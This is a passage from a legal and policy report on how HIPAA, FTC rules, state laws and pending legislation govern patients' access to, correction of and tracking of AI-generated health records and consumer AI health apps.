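These are allegations, and Sharp declined to comment on them while the case was pending. No court appears to have ruled on them by December 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* calls the case one of the first known suits against a health system over this kind of AI.

HIPAA's accounting of disclosures would not have helped Saucedo if Abridge was Sharp's business associate and used the audio only to draft notes. He learned of the recording by reading a statement about consent that the software had put in his chart, and he might never have known without it.

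Other patients have since brought similar cases, all of them involving Abridge:

- On 8 April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in a federal court in California, TechTarget reports, also over recording without consent.
- A class action in Pennsylvania alleges that AI recording by health care providers breaks that state's wiretapping law, according to O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*.
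- Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faces a suit alleging that it let the vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products, as reported by Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

The Dayton allegation may be the most serious under HIPAA, because improving a vendor's own product is harder to justify as part of the hospital's treatment or operations.

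Unlike HIPAA, recording laws let these patients sue in their own names, possibly without having to prove a financial loss. But the laws apply to conversations. Patients would struggle to bring the same claim over the use of a risk model that reads test results or an agent that searches old notes, because neither records anybody speaking.

### The proposed changes to the Security Rule

HHS's proposal of January 2025 would improve the logs but give patients no right to them. It would require organisations to keep a written inventory of their technology, which HHS would expect to include any AI software that creates, receives, stores or sends electronic PHI, or that the organisation trains on such data. Their risk analyses would also have to consider how much PHI each AI tool can access, who receives the data, and who receives the output.

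The most useful change for tracing AI use in the Federal Register text is that each technology asset, including each software program, would need its own identifier, as each human user does. The heart failure patient's log could then list the risk model and the summary tool separately. Organisations would also have to record all activity in the relevant systems in real time, including the reading, copying and sending of PHI. Their systems would have to alert staff to signs of unauthorised activity by people or software. For example, someone should get a warning if an agent opened psychiatric notes that hospital policy barred it from opening.

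However, the proposal doesn't require organisations to log the reason for an access, and it doesn't specifically require them to keep a model's inputs and outputs. The law firm McGuireWoods pointed out that OCR could have set new ground rules for AI but asked for more comments instead. That was defensible for a cybersecurity rule in a fast-moving field, but it left the main questions about AI logs open.

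HHS has moved its target for issuing the final Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the government's regulatory agenda now lists the rule under "long term actions", and suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Alston & Bird also thinks a final rule is likely in some form, despite strong industry opposition. Requirements to inventory AI software and give each program an identifier seem cheap enough to be kept, while real-time recording of all activity would cost more and is easier to argue against. The current Security Rule stays in effect in the meantime, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* page.

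## Can a patient see and correct what an AI system produced about them?

Patients can usually see what an AI system wrote about them if it became part of their chart or helped somebody make a decision about them. They can also ask for corrections. HIPAA obliges the organisation to correct the record, but it doesn't oblige anyone to recalculate a score or retrain a model that relied on the mistake.

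### What is in a designated record set

The right of access covers PHI in a designated record set, which section 164.501 defines in three parts. For providers, the set includes medical and billing records. For health plans, it includes "enrollment, payment, claims adjudication, and case or medical management record systems", in the text Bricker Graydon reproduces. For both, it also includes any other records they use "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals.

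The first two parts cover whole categories of records, so a patient can get a note in her chart even if nobody ever acted on it. The third depends on how the organisation uses the record, and the words "in part" make it very broad. If a doctor orders a blood test because of a patient's pulse, her temperature and a sepsis score, the third part covers the score, even if the doctor would probably have ordered the test without it. The definition also includes records that a contractor maintains for the hospital, such as those on a vendor's servers.

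Under HHS's general guidance on access, the third part also covers records that an organisation uses to make decisions about any individual, even if it did not use them to make a decision about the patient who is asking. This matters for software that scores every patient but raises an alert about only a few.

HHS updated its explanation of the designated record set in August 2025 and gave examples of records that may fall outside it, such as peer review files, evaluations of staff performance, and records an insurer creates while developing its list of covered drugs. Organisations use these for general business decisions rather than decisions about individuals. A patient has no right to see the memos used to develop the drug list, but she can see her own prescriptions and claims, even if the memos relied on them. By the same logic, a hospital's report on how well its sepsis model performed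 is probably outside the set, while the scores the model gave a particular patient may be inside.

The guidance doesn't mention AI. Baker Donelson's *New and Updated HIPAA Privacy Rule FAQs* treats the update as a sign that OCR interprets the designated record set broadly, and advises providers to check that their data warehouses and other repositories can be used to answer access requests.

AHIMA and the American Medical Informatics Association argued in 2018 that HIPAA's definition of a "designated record set", the records a patient has a right to access, was too unclear for electronic records. They suggested either revising it or replacing it with a new "health data set" covering all the clinical, biomedical and claims data an organisation holds. A patient could then get access to an AI-generated score without showing that anyone had used it. Congress and HHS haven't adopted the proposal.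 The present rule, as reproduced by Bricker Graydon, requires each organisation to document which of its record sets patients can access, but not to publish the list.

### What patients can't demand

The right of access has two complete exceptions. The first is psychotherapy notes, which are a mental health professional's notes on a counselling session, kept apart from the rest of the chart. If a therapist's AI scribe files its summary in the ordinary chart, the exception doesn't apply. The second is information compiled for a lawsuit, or in reasonable anticipation of one. If a hospital's lawyers assemble a file of AI outputs after a patient's death, the hospital could withhold the file, but not the underlying records if they were already in a designated record set.

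An organisation can also refuse access in some narrower situations. For example, it can refuse if a licensed health professional decides that seeing the record is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The patient can then ask for a second professional to review the refusal. The organisation can also withhold records from clinical trial participants until the trial ends, if they agreed to wait.

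Organisations don't have to create anything new, including what HHS calls "explanatory materials or analyses". A patient can therefore ask for an existing score, but she can't make the hospital rerun the model or explain in writing why the score was high.

### Which AI outputs are covered?

Neither HHS nor the courts have settled how the definition applies to most AI outputs, so several of these classifications are judgments about which side has the better argument.

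| Item | Can the patient get it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note drafted by AI | Yes | It is part of the medical record |
| Unsigned draft | Disputed | Whether anyone used it for care |
| Audio of the visit | Disputed; one court has refused | Whether it is a record or raw material |
| Transcript | Disputed | Whether clinicians consult it |
| Risk score shown to a clinician | Almost certainly, if saved | The clinician used it at least in part |
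| Score from a live system, never shown | Disputed, but probably yes | Whether deciding not to raise an alert counts as a decision |
| Score from a silent trial | Probably not | The hospital used it only to test the model |
| Prompt | Mostly not | Whether it shaped a decision |
| Model's explanation | Yes, if shown and saved | Whether it already exists |
| Insurer's algorithmic recommendation | Almost certainly, if saved | It is in a claims or case management system |

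The signed note is the easiest case. Once a clinician signs an AI-drafted note, it is part of the medical record, just like a note she typed herself.

The best guidance on unsigned drafts comes from HHS's health technology office, which enforces a separate law against blocking the exchange of health information. It advised that draft notes may not be appropriate to release until they are final, but that they are part of the designated record set if anyone uses them to make health care decisions. If an AI scribe's draft lists a penicillin allergy and a nurse changes a prescription because of it before the doctor signs, the patient should be able to get the draft, even if the doctor later deletes the allergy. A draft that nobody opened is probably outside the set.

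Whether patients have a right to visit audio is a harder question. The Washington judge who ruled that they don't treated recordings as administrative, and hospitals have traditionally discarded doctors' dictation tapes after transcribing them. But the recording clearly contains PHI, and the note that guides the patient's care comes directly from it. The case for access is stronger for a transcript than for audio if the software shows the transcript beside the draft note so that the doctor can check one against the other, because she is then using it to decide what goes in the chart. AHIMA has long advised organisations to set a written policy on how to treat items such as audio files and alerts. Such a policy makes a hospital's answers consistent, but it can't narrow the legal definition.

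If a sepsis model scores a patient 480 times during her stay and only two scores cross the alert threshold, the hospital could argue that it never used the other 478, which nobody saw. But the software compared each of them with the threshold and did not alert the nurse, which looks like a decision about the patient. HHS's view that a record needn't have been used in a decision about the person requesting it also favours the patient. The hospital has a much better argument if it was testing the model for a few months and the model sent no alerts to anyone.

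Genetic testing offers a precedent. The legal scholar Barbara Evans and colleagues concluded in *Regulatory changes raise troubling questions for genomic testing* (2014) that patients could apparently obtain the uninterpreted gene data that laboratories store, as well as the finished report. HHS later advised that laboratories must supply a test's full gene variant information on request. Most of those variants never affect anyone's treatment, and many mean nothing to the doctor who ordered the test. If patients can have them, it is hard to see why a hospital should withhold a stored risk score just because no clinician read it.

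The standard instructions in a prompt contain no PHI, and the patient can already get any chart extracts in the prompt from the chart. A clinician's own question is the exception. If a doctor asks an AI agent whether a patient "has a history of seeking opioids" and then refuses her a painkiller, the question and answer together may be the best record of why the doctor refused. The patient has a good argument that the exchange was used in part to decide her treatment, although a vendor may have deleted it by the time she requests it.

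Some risk models display an explanation with each score, such as the three measurements that raised it most. If the hospital saves that explanation, patients should have the same access to it as to the score. Many systems generate the explanation only when a clinician clicks on the score, so the hospital may have no copy to give the patient.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case for including insurers' predictions is stronger than for most hospital outputs, because the definition names the systems that usually hold them. The best-known example is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how long she will need care after leaving hospital.

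In 2023 the news site STAT described an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman whose insurer, a company other than UnitedHealth, used the tool. The tool predicted a nursing home stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day. Her medical notes showed she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself.

That November, the families of two UnitedHealth members who had died filed a proposed class action in federal court in Minnesota. One of the members, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for 19 days of therapy in a nursing home and then stopped, against his doctors' advice, and his family paid for his care until he died about a year later.

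The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors, and that more than 90 percent of the patients who appealed won. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Those patients probably have unusually strong cases, so their success rate doesn't show that the tool is wrong 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth maintains that the tool only helps staff and families plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

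In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed the families to pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the company broke that promise.

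The lawsuit isn't about HIPAA, but the families allege that when patients and doctors asked for nH Predict's reports, staff refused because the information was proprietary.

If that happened, the refusal is hard to reconcile with the right of access. UnitedHealth's main defence wouldn't help it, because a report that helps staff plan a member's care belongs in a "case or medical management" system even if it has no effect on coverage. So a member wouldn't have to prove that the algorithm caused the denial of her claim to see what it predicted.

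The proprietary argument has some basis in law. The access rule's exceptions don't mention trade secrets, but the HIPAA statute bars its standards from requiring organisations to disclose them. In the early 2000s, Harcourt Assessment, a publisher of psychological tests, reported that HHS had confirmed that providers could withhold test materials on this ground. The argument could reasonably protect nH Predict's formula or source code. It seems far-fetched for the prediction itself, since a patient couldn't build a rival product from knowing that the tool predicted 16.6 days for her.

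### The new access rules

The November 2026 rule changes how quickly patients get their records and what they pay, but apparently not which records they can get. It sets a 15-day deadline and allows one 30-day extension, which reduces the longest lawful wait from 60 days to 45. HHS originally proposed limiting the extension to 15 days, which would have reduced the longest wait to 30.

Industry groups had wanted to keep the old limits. In *OCR Consultation*, a presentation to HHS for WEDI, Tennant (2026) pointed out that organisations may have to collect records from several facilities, computer systems and business associates, and that a physician may need to review them before release. These difficulties are real for AI outputs, which vendors often hold. But the deadline doesn't change when a business associate holds the records, according to *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational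 Test*, an article from the compliance directory HIPAA Path. Some older vendor contracts can stay as they are until January 2028, so a hospital may have to meet the new deadline before its AI vendor has agreed to help.

The shorter deadline could matter where vendors delete material on a schedule, because the right of access lasts only as long as the organisation keeps the information. If a vendor deletes audio or transcripts after 30 days, a hospital that takes 30 days to answer a request may find them already gone. A hospital that let the deletion go ahead after receiving a request would have trouble defending that decision, but a patient who first asks on day 31 has no right to the deleted file.

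Inspecting records in person will be free, like access through portals and apps. For other copies, organisations can charge for copying labour, supplies for paper copies, postage, and a summary if the patient agreed to one. Gayed notes that organisations must post their fees online and where they provide care, and can no longer use the flat $6.50 fee that HHS guidance allowed for electronic copies. HHS expects the fee changes to save patients about $1.47 million a year, or less than one cent per US resident.

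Free portal access will help mostly with signed notes and test results, because portals rarely show risk scores, drafts or prompts. To get those, a patient will normally have to make a specific request and wait for someone to search. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule* warns organisations that they can't accept requests only through a portal, and that asking a patient to clarify a request doesn't pause the deadline. A vague request for "everything the AI said about me" therefore still has to be answered on time, though a patient who asks for her sepsis score and gives the dates of her stay is more likely to get it.

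Patients can ask for their records in a particular format, and the organisation must provide it if it can readily do so. Someone who wants five days of scores as a spreadsheet should get one if the hospital's system can export it. HHS dropped a proposal that would have given patients a general right to photograph or film records while inspecting them. Photographs would have let patients easily capture a score or explanation that a system displays on screen but leaves out of printed copies. WEDI had objected that the proposal would disrupt care and could expose other patients' records.

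By early December, HHS didn't appear to have issued the separate proposal on response times that Inside Privacy listed for November. The final rule already contains the 15-day limit, so the proposal may be redundant unless HHS wants to shorten the limit again.

### How often are AI-drafted notes wrong?

Access is more valuable if patients find mistakes worth correcting, and AI-drafted notes can contain serious ones. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written from 450 consultations. The doctors judged 1.47 percent of the sentences to be hallucinations, unsupported by the transcript, and rated 44 percent of those as major errors that could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.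 The model also omitted 3.45 percent of the relevant content.

Because a note has many sentences, a rate of 1.47 percent works out to roughly one unsupported sentence for every two or three notes, and one major error for every five or so. No doctor had yet edited these drafts, and the researchers found that changing the model's instructions reduced the errors. Newer models probably do better.

It is fairer to compare AI notes with human notes than with an error-free standard. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan, Mahal and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI scribe's notes on 97 visits with notes that clinicians wrote from the same recordings. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the human ones. They still preferred the AI notes somewhat more often, partly because they were more thorough. Staff of the company that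 makes the scribe took part in the study, so the overall quality scores warrant some caution. The hallucination finding warrants less, since it went against the company's product.

Doctors are supposed to catch the errors before they sign, but they often don't. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley, McCurry and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with deliberate errors in four of the replies. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four, and 35 to 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. A visit note may be easier to check because the doctor was at the visit, but she may have seen many other patients before reviewing it.

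Patients are a useful second check on their notes because they know details such as whether they smoke or which knee hurts, and they have good reason to read carefully. In a 2020 survey of more than 22,000 US patients who had read their visit notes, about one in five reported finding a mistake, and 42 percent of those considered it serious. The survey was done before AI scribes were common.

### Asking for a correction

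A patient who finds an error can use the right of amendment to request a correction. The hospital may require the request to be in writing and to give a reason. It has 60 days to act, and can take another 30 if it explains the delay in writing. The November rule apparently does not change these deadlines, so a patient could get her note in two weeks and then wait three months for a decision on correcting it.

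The hospital can refuse on four grounds:

- it didn't create the information, unless whoever did is no longer available to amend it;
- the information isn't in a designated record set;
- the patient has no right to see it;
- it is already accurate and complete.

For a signed note, only the last ground is likely to matter. The hospital can't deny that the note is its own just because a vendor's software drafted it, since the vendor was working for the hospital and a clinician adopted the text. Disputes will often depend on whether the patient's memory or the chart is right. Jose Saucedo, the patient suing Sharp HealthCare, says his notes falsely record that he consented to an AI scribe. If he asked for an amendment, the recording could help settle the dispute, but it may no longer exist.

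If the hospital refuses, it must explain why in writing. The patient can submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital can add a rebuttal. These must accompany the disputed information whenever the hospital later discloses it.

If the hospital agrees to an amendment, it must identify the affected records and add the amendment or a link to it. It doesn't have to delete the original words. It must also make reasonable efforts to tell anyone the patient names about the amendment, along with anyone it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms her. Another hospital or insurer covered by HIPAA that receives the notice must amend its own records.

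Keeping the original text makes sense for human readers, who can see that someone corrected it and when. But if an AI scribe wrote that a patient drinks heavily and the hospital later attaches a correction, a summary tool might read the note and miss the attachment. Copies of the sentence in later notes will also remain unless the hospital finds them.

### Scores and models built on the mistake

Suppose a readmission model used the false statement about drinking and raised the patient's predicted risk from 9 percent to 21 percent. Correcting the note doesn't change the stored score. Rerunning the model on the corrected data may give her a lower score the same day, but the amendment rule doesn't require the hospital to rerun it. An insurer that has already used the old score to refuse a request doesn't have to reconsider either, so she would need to go through the insurer's appeal process.

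She could ask the hospital to amend the score. The hospital might reply that 21 percent is an accurate record of what the model produced that day, which is true but doesn't help her. A prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because a patient with a 21 percent risk will probably stay out of hospital. Her best option would be to request a note beside the score stating that it relied on incorrect information. The hospital could then complete the record without anyone having to agree on her true risk.

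When HHS first proposed giving patients the right to amend their records in 1999, it wrote that the process concerned only the content of records and wasn't a way to review decisions such as insurers' coverage determinations. That limit was sensible when a person made the decision and could look at the file again. It works less well when software uses one wrong sentence to calculate a new score every hour and passes the result to other systems.

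A model trained on the faulty note is harder for a patient to correct than the note itself, because nobody can annotate the model's parameters. A single error probably has little effect on them, but repeated errors matter more. If an AI scribe regularly misstates how much alcohol patients drink, a model trained on its notes could learn the wrong relationship between drinking and readmission. It could then make wrong predictions for patients whose own charts are correct and who therefore have nothing to amend.

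## What happens when patients send their records to a consumer AI app?

When a patient sends her records to a consumer AI app, HIPAA normally doesn't protect the app's copy. She keeps her rights over the hospital's copy, but HIPAA doesn't require the app company to show her what it holds, correct it, or list who else has received it. Any rights she has against the company come from its own terms, consumer protection law and, in a few states, health data laws.

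### How the records leave HIPAA

Suppose the woman with tuberculosis wants an AI app to explain her treatment. In the app, she picks her hospital from a list, signs in to her patient portal account and approves the transfer. The hospital's system then sends the app her notes, test results and medication list.

When a patient has her hospital records sent to a consumer AI app, the hospital is legally answering a request under her right of access, much as if it had handed her a copy. The accounting of disclosures excludes disclosures to the patient, so the transfer probably won't appear there. If the app company later passes her diagnosis to an advertiser, the hospital's accounting won't include that either, and the company doesn't have to produce an accounting of its own.

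The app's copy may also stay wrong after the hospital corrects her chart. If the hospital amends a wrong allergy, she can ask the hospital to tell the app company, but HIPAA doesn't require the company to change its copy. The app may go on giving advice based on the wrong allergy.

Whether HIPAA applies depends on whom the company running the app works for. If a hospital hires a company to run an AI assistant for its patients, the company is a business associate and HIPAA still applies.

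### Personal health applications in the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule formally calls these apps "personal health applications". According to Pennic, the definition covers consumer-directed apps not managed by a covered entity or business associate. His examples are tools in Medicare's app library and apps that let patients retrieve their own records through TEFCA, a national network for exchanging health records. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) adds that the rule distinguishes apps used primarily by or for the individual from products that act for a health care organisation.

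An AI app that retrieves a patient's records at her request seems to fit. The case would be harder if the company mainly wanted the records for itself, for example to train models. HHS's 2021 proposal would have excluded apps that manage information primarily for their developer, but a hospital would have trouble identifying them.

A patient can have any electronic PHI in her designated record set sent to her app, free of charge, as long as the hospital can produce it in the form the app needs. HIPAA Path notes that her right to have records sent to somebody else, such as a lawyer, covers only information that is also in an EHR. Her right to have records sent to her app could include stored sepsis scores, but the standard connections between EHRs and apps carry a set list of data, such as notes, test results and medications, that rarely includes risk scores.

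Hospitals have some discretion over how they check a request, but they can't impose unreasonable identity checks. A coalition that included CHIME, an association of health information executives, warned HHS that a hospital has to separately confirm who is asking, which record is theirs, and whether they authorised this recipient. The rule lets a hospital contact the patient if it doubts the recipient's authority. According to HIPAA Path, the rule doesn't specifically confirm that the hospital may call the patient to check that she asked for a transfer to a particular app. This gap is awkward because a thief with a patient's portal password could send her whole history to an app in seconds.

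A hospital can't refuse to send a patient's records to an app just because it distrusts the app. According to The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, which describes the rules before November, OCR treats a refusal as a violation unless the hospital can show that connecting to the app would endanger its systems. Under HHS guidance from 2019, the hospital generally isn't liable for what an independent app does with the records afterwards.

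The hospital may warn the patient that HIPAA won't protect the app's copy, but apparently it doesn't have to. HIPAA Path treats the content of any warning as the organisation's own decision. The hospital must word a warning carefully, because a separate federal law penalises providers for obstructing the exchange of records. Accurate and even-handed information about an app's privacy practices is acceptable, according to the government's health technology office, but a warning designed to scare patients away probably isn't.

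### Should transfers be this easy?

Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well, argued for easier transfers at a conference in November 2026. Her daughter's rare disease requires specialists in several states, and tracking her care has involved over 40 portals, Health Data Management reports. Many of the portals ran on the same software but still needed separate accounts. Valdes also said that, in one incident, her daughter's providers had not shared a warning that a treatment was unsafe for her. She wants patients to have a single verified identity that works at every organisation holding their records.

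On the same panel, Lisa Bari of the health data company Innovaccer called the current arrangement an attempt to "retrofit a system that was built for billing". Both companies make money by moving health data, and b.well provides the connection to medical records for ChatGPT Health, discussed below. Still, the problem Valdes describes is real, and an app that could combine 40 partial records would be useful to a family like hers.

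Privacy groups mostly object to what may happen after the transfer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the BBC that the company had to keep health data strictly separate from what ChatGPT learns in other conversations, especially because it was considering advertising. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out that OpenAI is limited only by its own promises, which it can change.

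Earlier health apps give some grounds for this concern. In a 2019 study in the *BMJ*, Quinn Grundy and colleagues tested 24 popular apps about medicines with invented users and found that 19 shared user data outside the app. Customer data can also be sold when a company fails. The genetic testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and then sold its customers' data along with the rest of the business.

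These are good arguments for regulating the apps but weaker ones for slowing the transfers, because a patient who can't connect her records can still download them and paste them into a chatbot, where she may have less protection.

### ChatGPT Health and Claude

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. The company reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. Users can add data from Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, and US users can also connect their medical records.

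At launch, OpenAI promised not to use conversations in this space to train its "foundation models", the large general models behind its products. The promise doesn't obviously cover smaller models, such as those that screen conversations for safety. Users can view and delete the health information saved in ChatGPT's memory, and can disconnect their records at any time. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but keeps some longer for legal or security reasons. The legal exception can affect a great many people, as it did when a 2025 court order in the *New York Times* case covered deleted consumer chats.

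The promise about training applies only to the Health space. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation on a personal account, OpenAI may use what the user types or uploads for training unless she has turned that setting off. A patient who uploads a discharge letter to an ordinary chat by mistake may not notice that different terms apply.

Anthropic added similar features to its Claude chatbot four days after OpenAI's launch. Paying subscribers in the US could connect medical records through a company called HealthEx and lab results through another called Function, with Apple and Android health data to follow. Anthropic said users must opt in, can choose what to share and can disconnect at any time, and that it doesn't train models on this health data.

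Both companies also sell to hospitals. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare the day after ChatGPT Health. The first customers included Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital, and OpenAI offers customers of this product a business associate contract. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare, which it describes as ready for use under HIPAA, at the same time as its consumer features. HIPAA therefore covers OpenAI's copy of a chart when a doctor has ChatGPT summarise it under the hospital's contract, but not when the patient has ChatGPT Health summarise the same chart at home.

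A patient using a consumer app can read both her questions and the answers as the exchange happens, whereas she usually can't see a hospital's inference log. She can't see how either the app or the hospital handles her records internally. Neither company's launch announcement offered users a list of the staff and contractors who had opened their records.

### The FTC's breach rule

The main federal rule for health apps outside HIPAA is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2009. It applies to vendors of personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and are kept mainly for the individual. If a breach exposes identifiable health information, the vendor must tell the people affected and the FTC. The FTC's 2024 revision of the rule explains that the vendor must also tell prominent media outlets if the breach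 affects 500 or more residents of a state.

Under the rule, a company that shares its users' data without their authorisation has had a breach, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC took this position in *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), where it also admitted that it had never enforced the rule. According to HIPAA Journal, the first two companies to face action were GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and Easy Healthcare, which makes the fertility app Premom. In February 2023, the FTC alleged that GoodRx had given Facebook, Google and others information about users' medicines and conditions for advertising, and GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million. That May, Easy Healthcare agreed to pay the FTC $100,000 over similar allegations.

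The 2024 revision made the broad reading part of the rule. Rebecca Gwilt's *FTC Finalizes Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* explains that a breach now expressly includes an unauthorised disclosure. According to Carlton Fields' *4 tips for health tech apps*, the revised rule also covers websites, apps and connected devices that let people track diseases, diagnoses or treatment.

In 2026 the FTC withdrew the 2021 statement. This probably changes little, because the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* lists among its reasons that the 2024 rule has superseded the statement. The agency also said that health privacy remains a priority, citing its action with several states on 29 July 2026 against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over alleged deceptive and unlawful privacy practices.

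ChatGPT Health probably falls under the rule, since it draws on hospital records and fitness apps on the user's behalf. Claude probably does too when a user has connected her records. It is less certain that the rule covers a plain chatbot into which someone types a diagnosis. The FTC doesn't appear to have used the rule against an AI company yet.

If it did apply, the notice would have to tell patients which third parties acquired their data, or describe those parties if naming them would put someone at risk, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *final changes to health breach notification rule*. HIPAA's own breach notices needn't include this. But the rule covers only unauthorised sharing. If a user agreed to terms that let the company give her data to a research partner, she gets no notice when it does.

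The FTC can also treat a broken privacy promise as deception and act against the company. It warned in 2024 that companies that quietly rewrite their terms to use existing data for AI may be breaking the law. A promise not to train on health records therefore has some legal force, although users must rely on the FTC or a state to enforce the law against deception.

### Washington's list of recipients

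Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, gives users of consumer apps the closest thing to an accounting of disclosures. It protects Washington residents and people whose health data a business collects or processes in the state. The act exempts PHI, but a consumer app's copy of a hospital record is normally no longer PHI.

Under the Act, a consumer can ask a business whether it holds her health data and can access that data. She can also get a list of all the third parties and affiliated companies that the business has shared the data with or sold it to, with an email address or other online way to contact the third parties. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend that by another 45.

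The Act's definition of health data includes conclusions that a company draws by algorithm from other information. If an AI app infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant, the Act covers that conclusion.

| | HIPAA accounting | FTC breach notice | Washington list |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the patient gets it | By asking | Automatically, after a breach | By asking |
| Names recipients? | Yes | Yes, with a safety exception | Yes |
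| Routine sharing with other companies | Leaves out treatment, payment and operations | Leaves out authorised sharing | Included |
| Contractors working for the company | Mostly left out | Left out if authorised | Left out |
| Date and purpose of each transfer | Yes | Date of the breach, if known | Not required |
| Training by the company itself | No | Probably not | No |

The Washington list is better than HIPAA's at showing who else has a patient's information, which is what most patients would ask, because it has no general exception for the company's business operations. The patient who suspected that her insurer had passed her diagnosis to a data company would learn nothing from a HIPAA accounting, but if an app had passed it on, the Washington list should name the data company.

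The list has gaps of its own. "Sharing" doesn't include sending data to a processor, the Act's term for a contractor that handles data on the company's instructions, so the list needn't include the cloud company that runs an app's model. Sharing also doesn't include transferring the data to a buyer in a merger or bankruptcy, provided the buyer follows the Act. Without dates or purposes, a user may also struggle to tell why a company is on the list.

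The Act goes further than HIPAA in two other ways. Consumers can have their data deleted, and the company must pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with, who must delete it too. The Act doesn't specify whether this applies to a model already trained on the data. Consumers can also sue under the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show an injury to their business or property, which would be difficult for someone whose only complaint is that a company read her records.

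Nevada has a similar law, but it doesn't give patients the right to sue. Most other states have no comparable law specifically for consumer health data.

### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act, a bill in Congress, would require HHS, in consultation with the FTC, to write national privacy, security and breach rules for organisations that hold health data outside HIPAA. The rules would have to protect people at least as well as HIPAA does, and would include limits on use and disclosure, a right to request deletion, and fines on a scale like HIPAA's. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, introduced the bill in November 2025, and the committee approved it 22 to 0 in summer 2026, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*.

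The bill would also require hospitals to clearly warn patients who request their records under the right of access that HIPAA will no longer protect the released records and that the recipient may share them. The warning would cost hospitals little and would probably help some patients, though many would click past it, as they do with most notices.

The version of the bill Cassidy introduced would require HHS to issue guidance on how HIPAA's minimum necessary standard applies to AI. That could limit how much of a chart an AI system receives, but it wouldn't let the patient know that the system had received it. The committee may have changed this provision before the vote.

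How much patients could learn about an app's sharing would depend on the rules HHS wrote. If HHS copied HIPAA's accounting rules, including the exceptions, an app could leave out any sharing it classed as part of its own operations, and patients would learn less from the national list than from Washington's. HHS still hasn't finished the accounting rules required by the 2009 HITECH Act, so it may be slow to write these too. Johnson expects the new rules could take years even if the bill passes.

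The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the bill as of early December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

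## Do AI transparency rules tell patients what HIPAA does not?

AI transparency rules give patients a little information that HIPAA doesn't, mainly that a provider is using AI. California and Texas require some notices when providers use AI to write to patients or help diagnose them. But these notices don't show patients where their information went or whether a developer trained a model on it. The main federal rule provided information to clinicians and hospitals rather than patients, and HHS is removing that part on 28 December 2026.

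### What OCR has said about AI

OCR doesn't appear to have issued guidance on how the accounting of disclosures or the right of access applies to AI. Its public statements about AI have mostly concerned discrimination and security.

In January 2025 Melanie Fontes Rainer, then the director of OCR, wrote to health care organisations urging them not to use AI in discriminatory ways and reminding them that their use of AI must comply with HIPAA, according to *Feds Tell Health Sector to Watch for Bias in AI Decisions*. OCR also enforces a separate nondiscrimination rule, under which hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or disability. They must also try to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination, but they can do all this without telling patients which tools they use.

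OCR's current director, Paula Stannard, told a HIPAA conference in April 2026 that organisations should apply the Security Rule to AI as they would to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). OCR's main worries were data leaks, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and organisations sending PHI to AI companies without a business associate contract. Morgan Lewis' lawyers suggested that patients should understand whether AI is processing their information, which systems are involved and how long the data is stored. HIPAA doesn't specifically require this.

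Treating AI like any other technology works fairly well for security because the Security Rule is flexible. It helps less with questions about patients' rights, such as whether a patient can get a risk score that no clinician saw.

OCR could have answered that question in August 2025, when it revised its FAQs on the designated record set, but it didn't mention AI. TechTarget pointed out that the FAQs don't change the regulations, so an answer would only have been OCR's interpretation. Hospitals would probably have followed it anyway, since OCR decides whom to penalise. Morgan Lewis reports that OCR is prioritising complaints about denied access, especially from parents seeking their children's records, so a complaint about a withheld AI score could produce the first official answer.

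### Model cards for predictive tools

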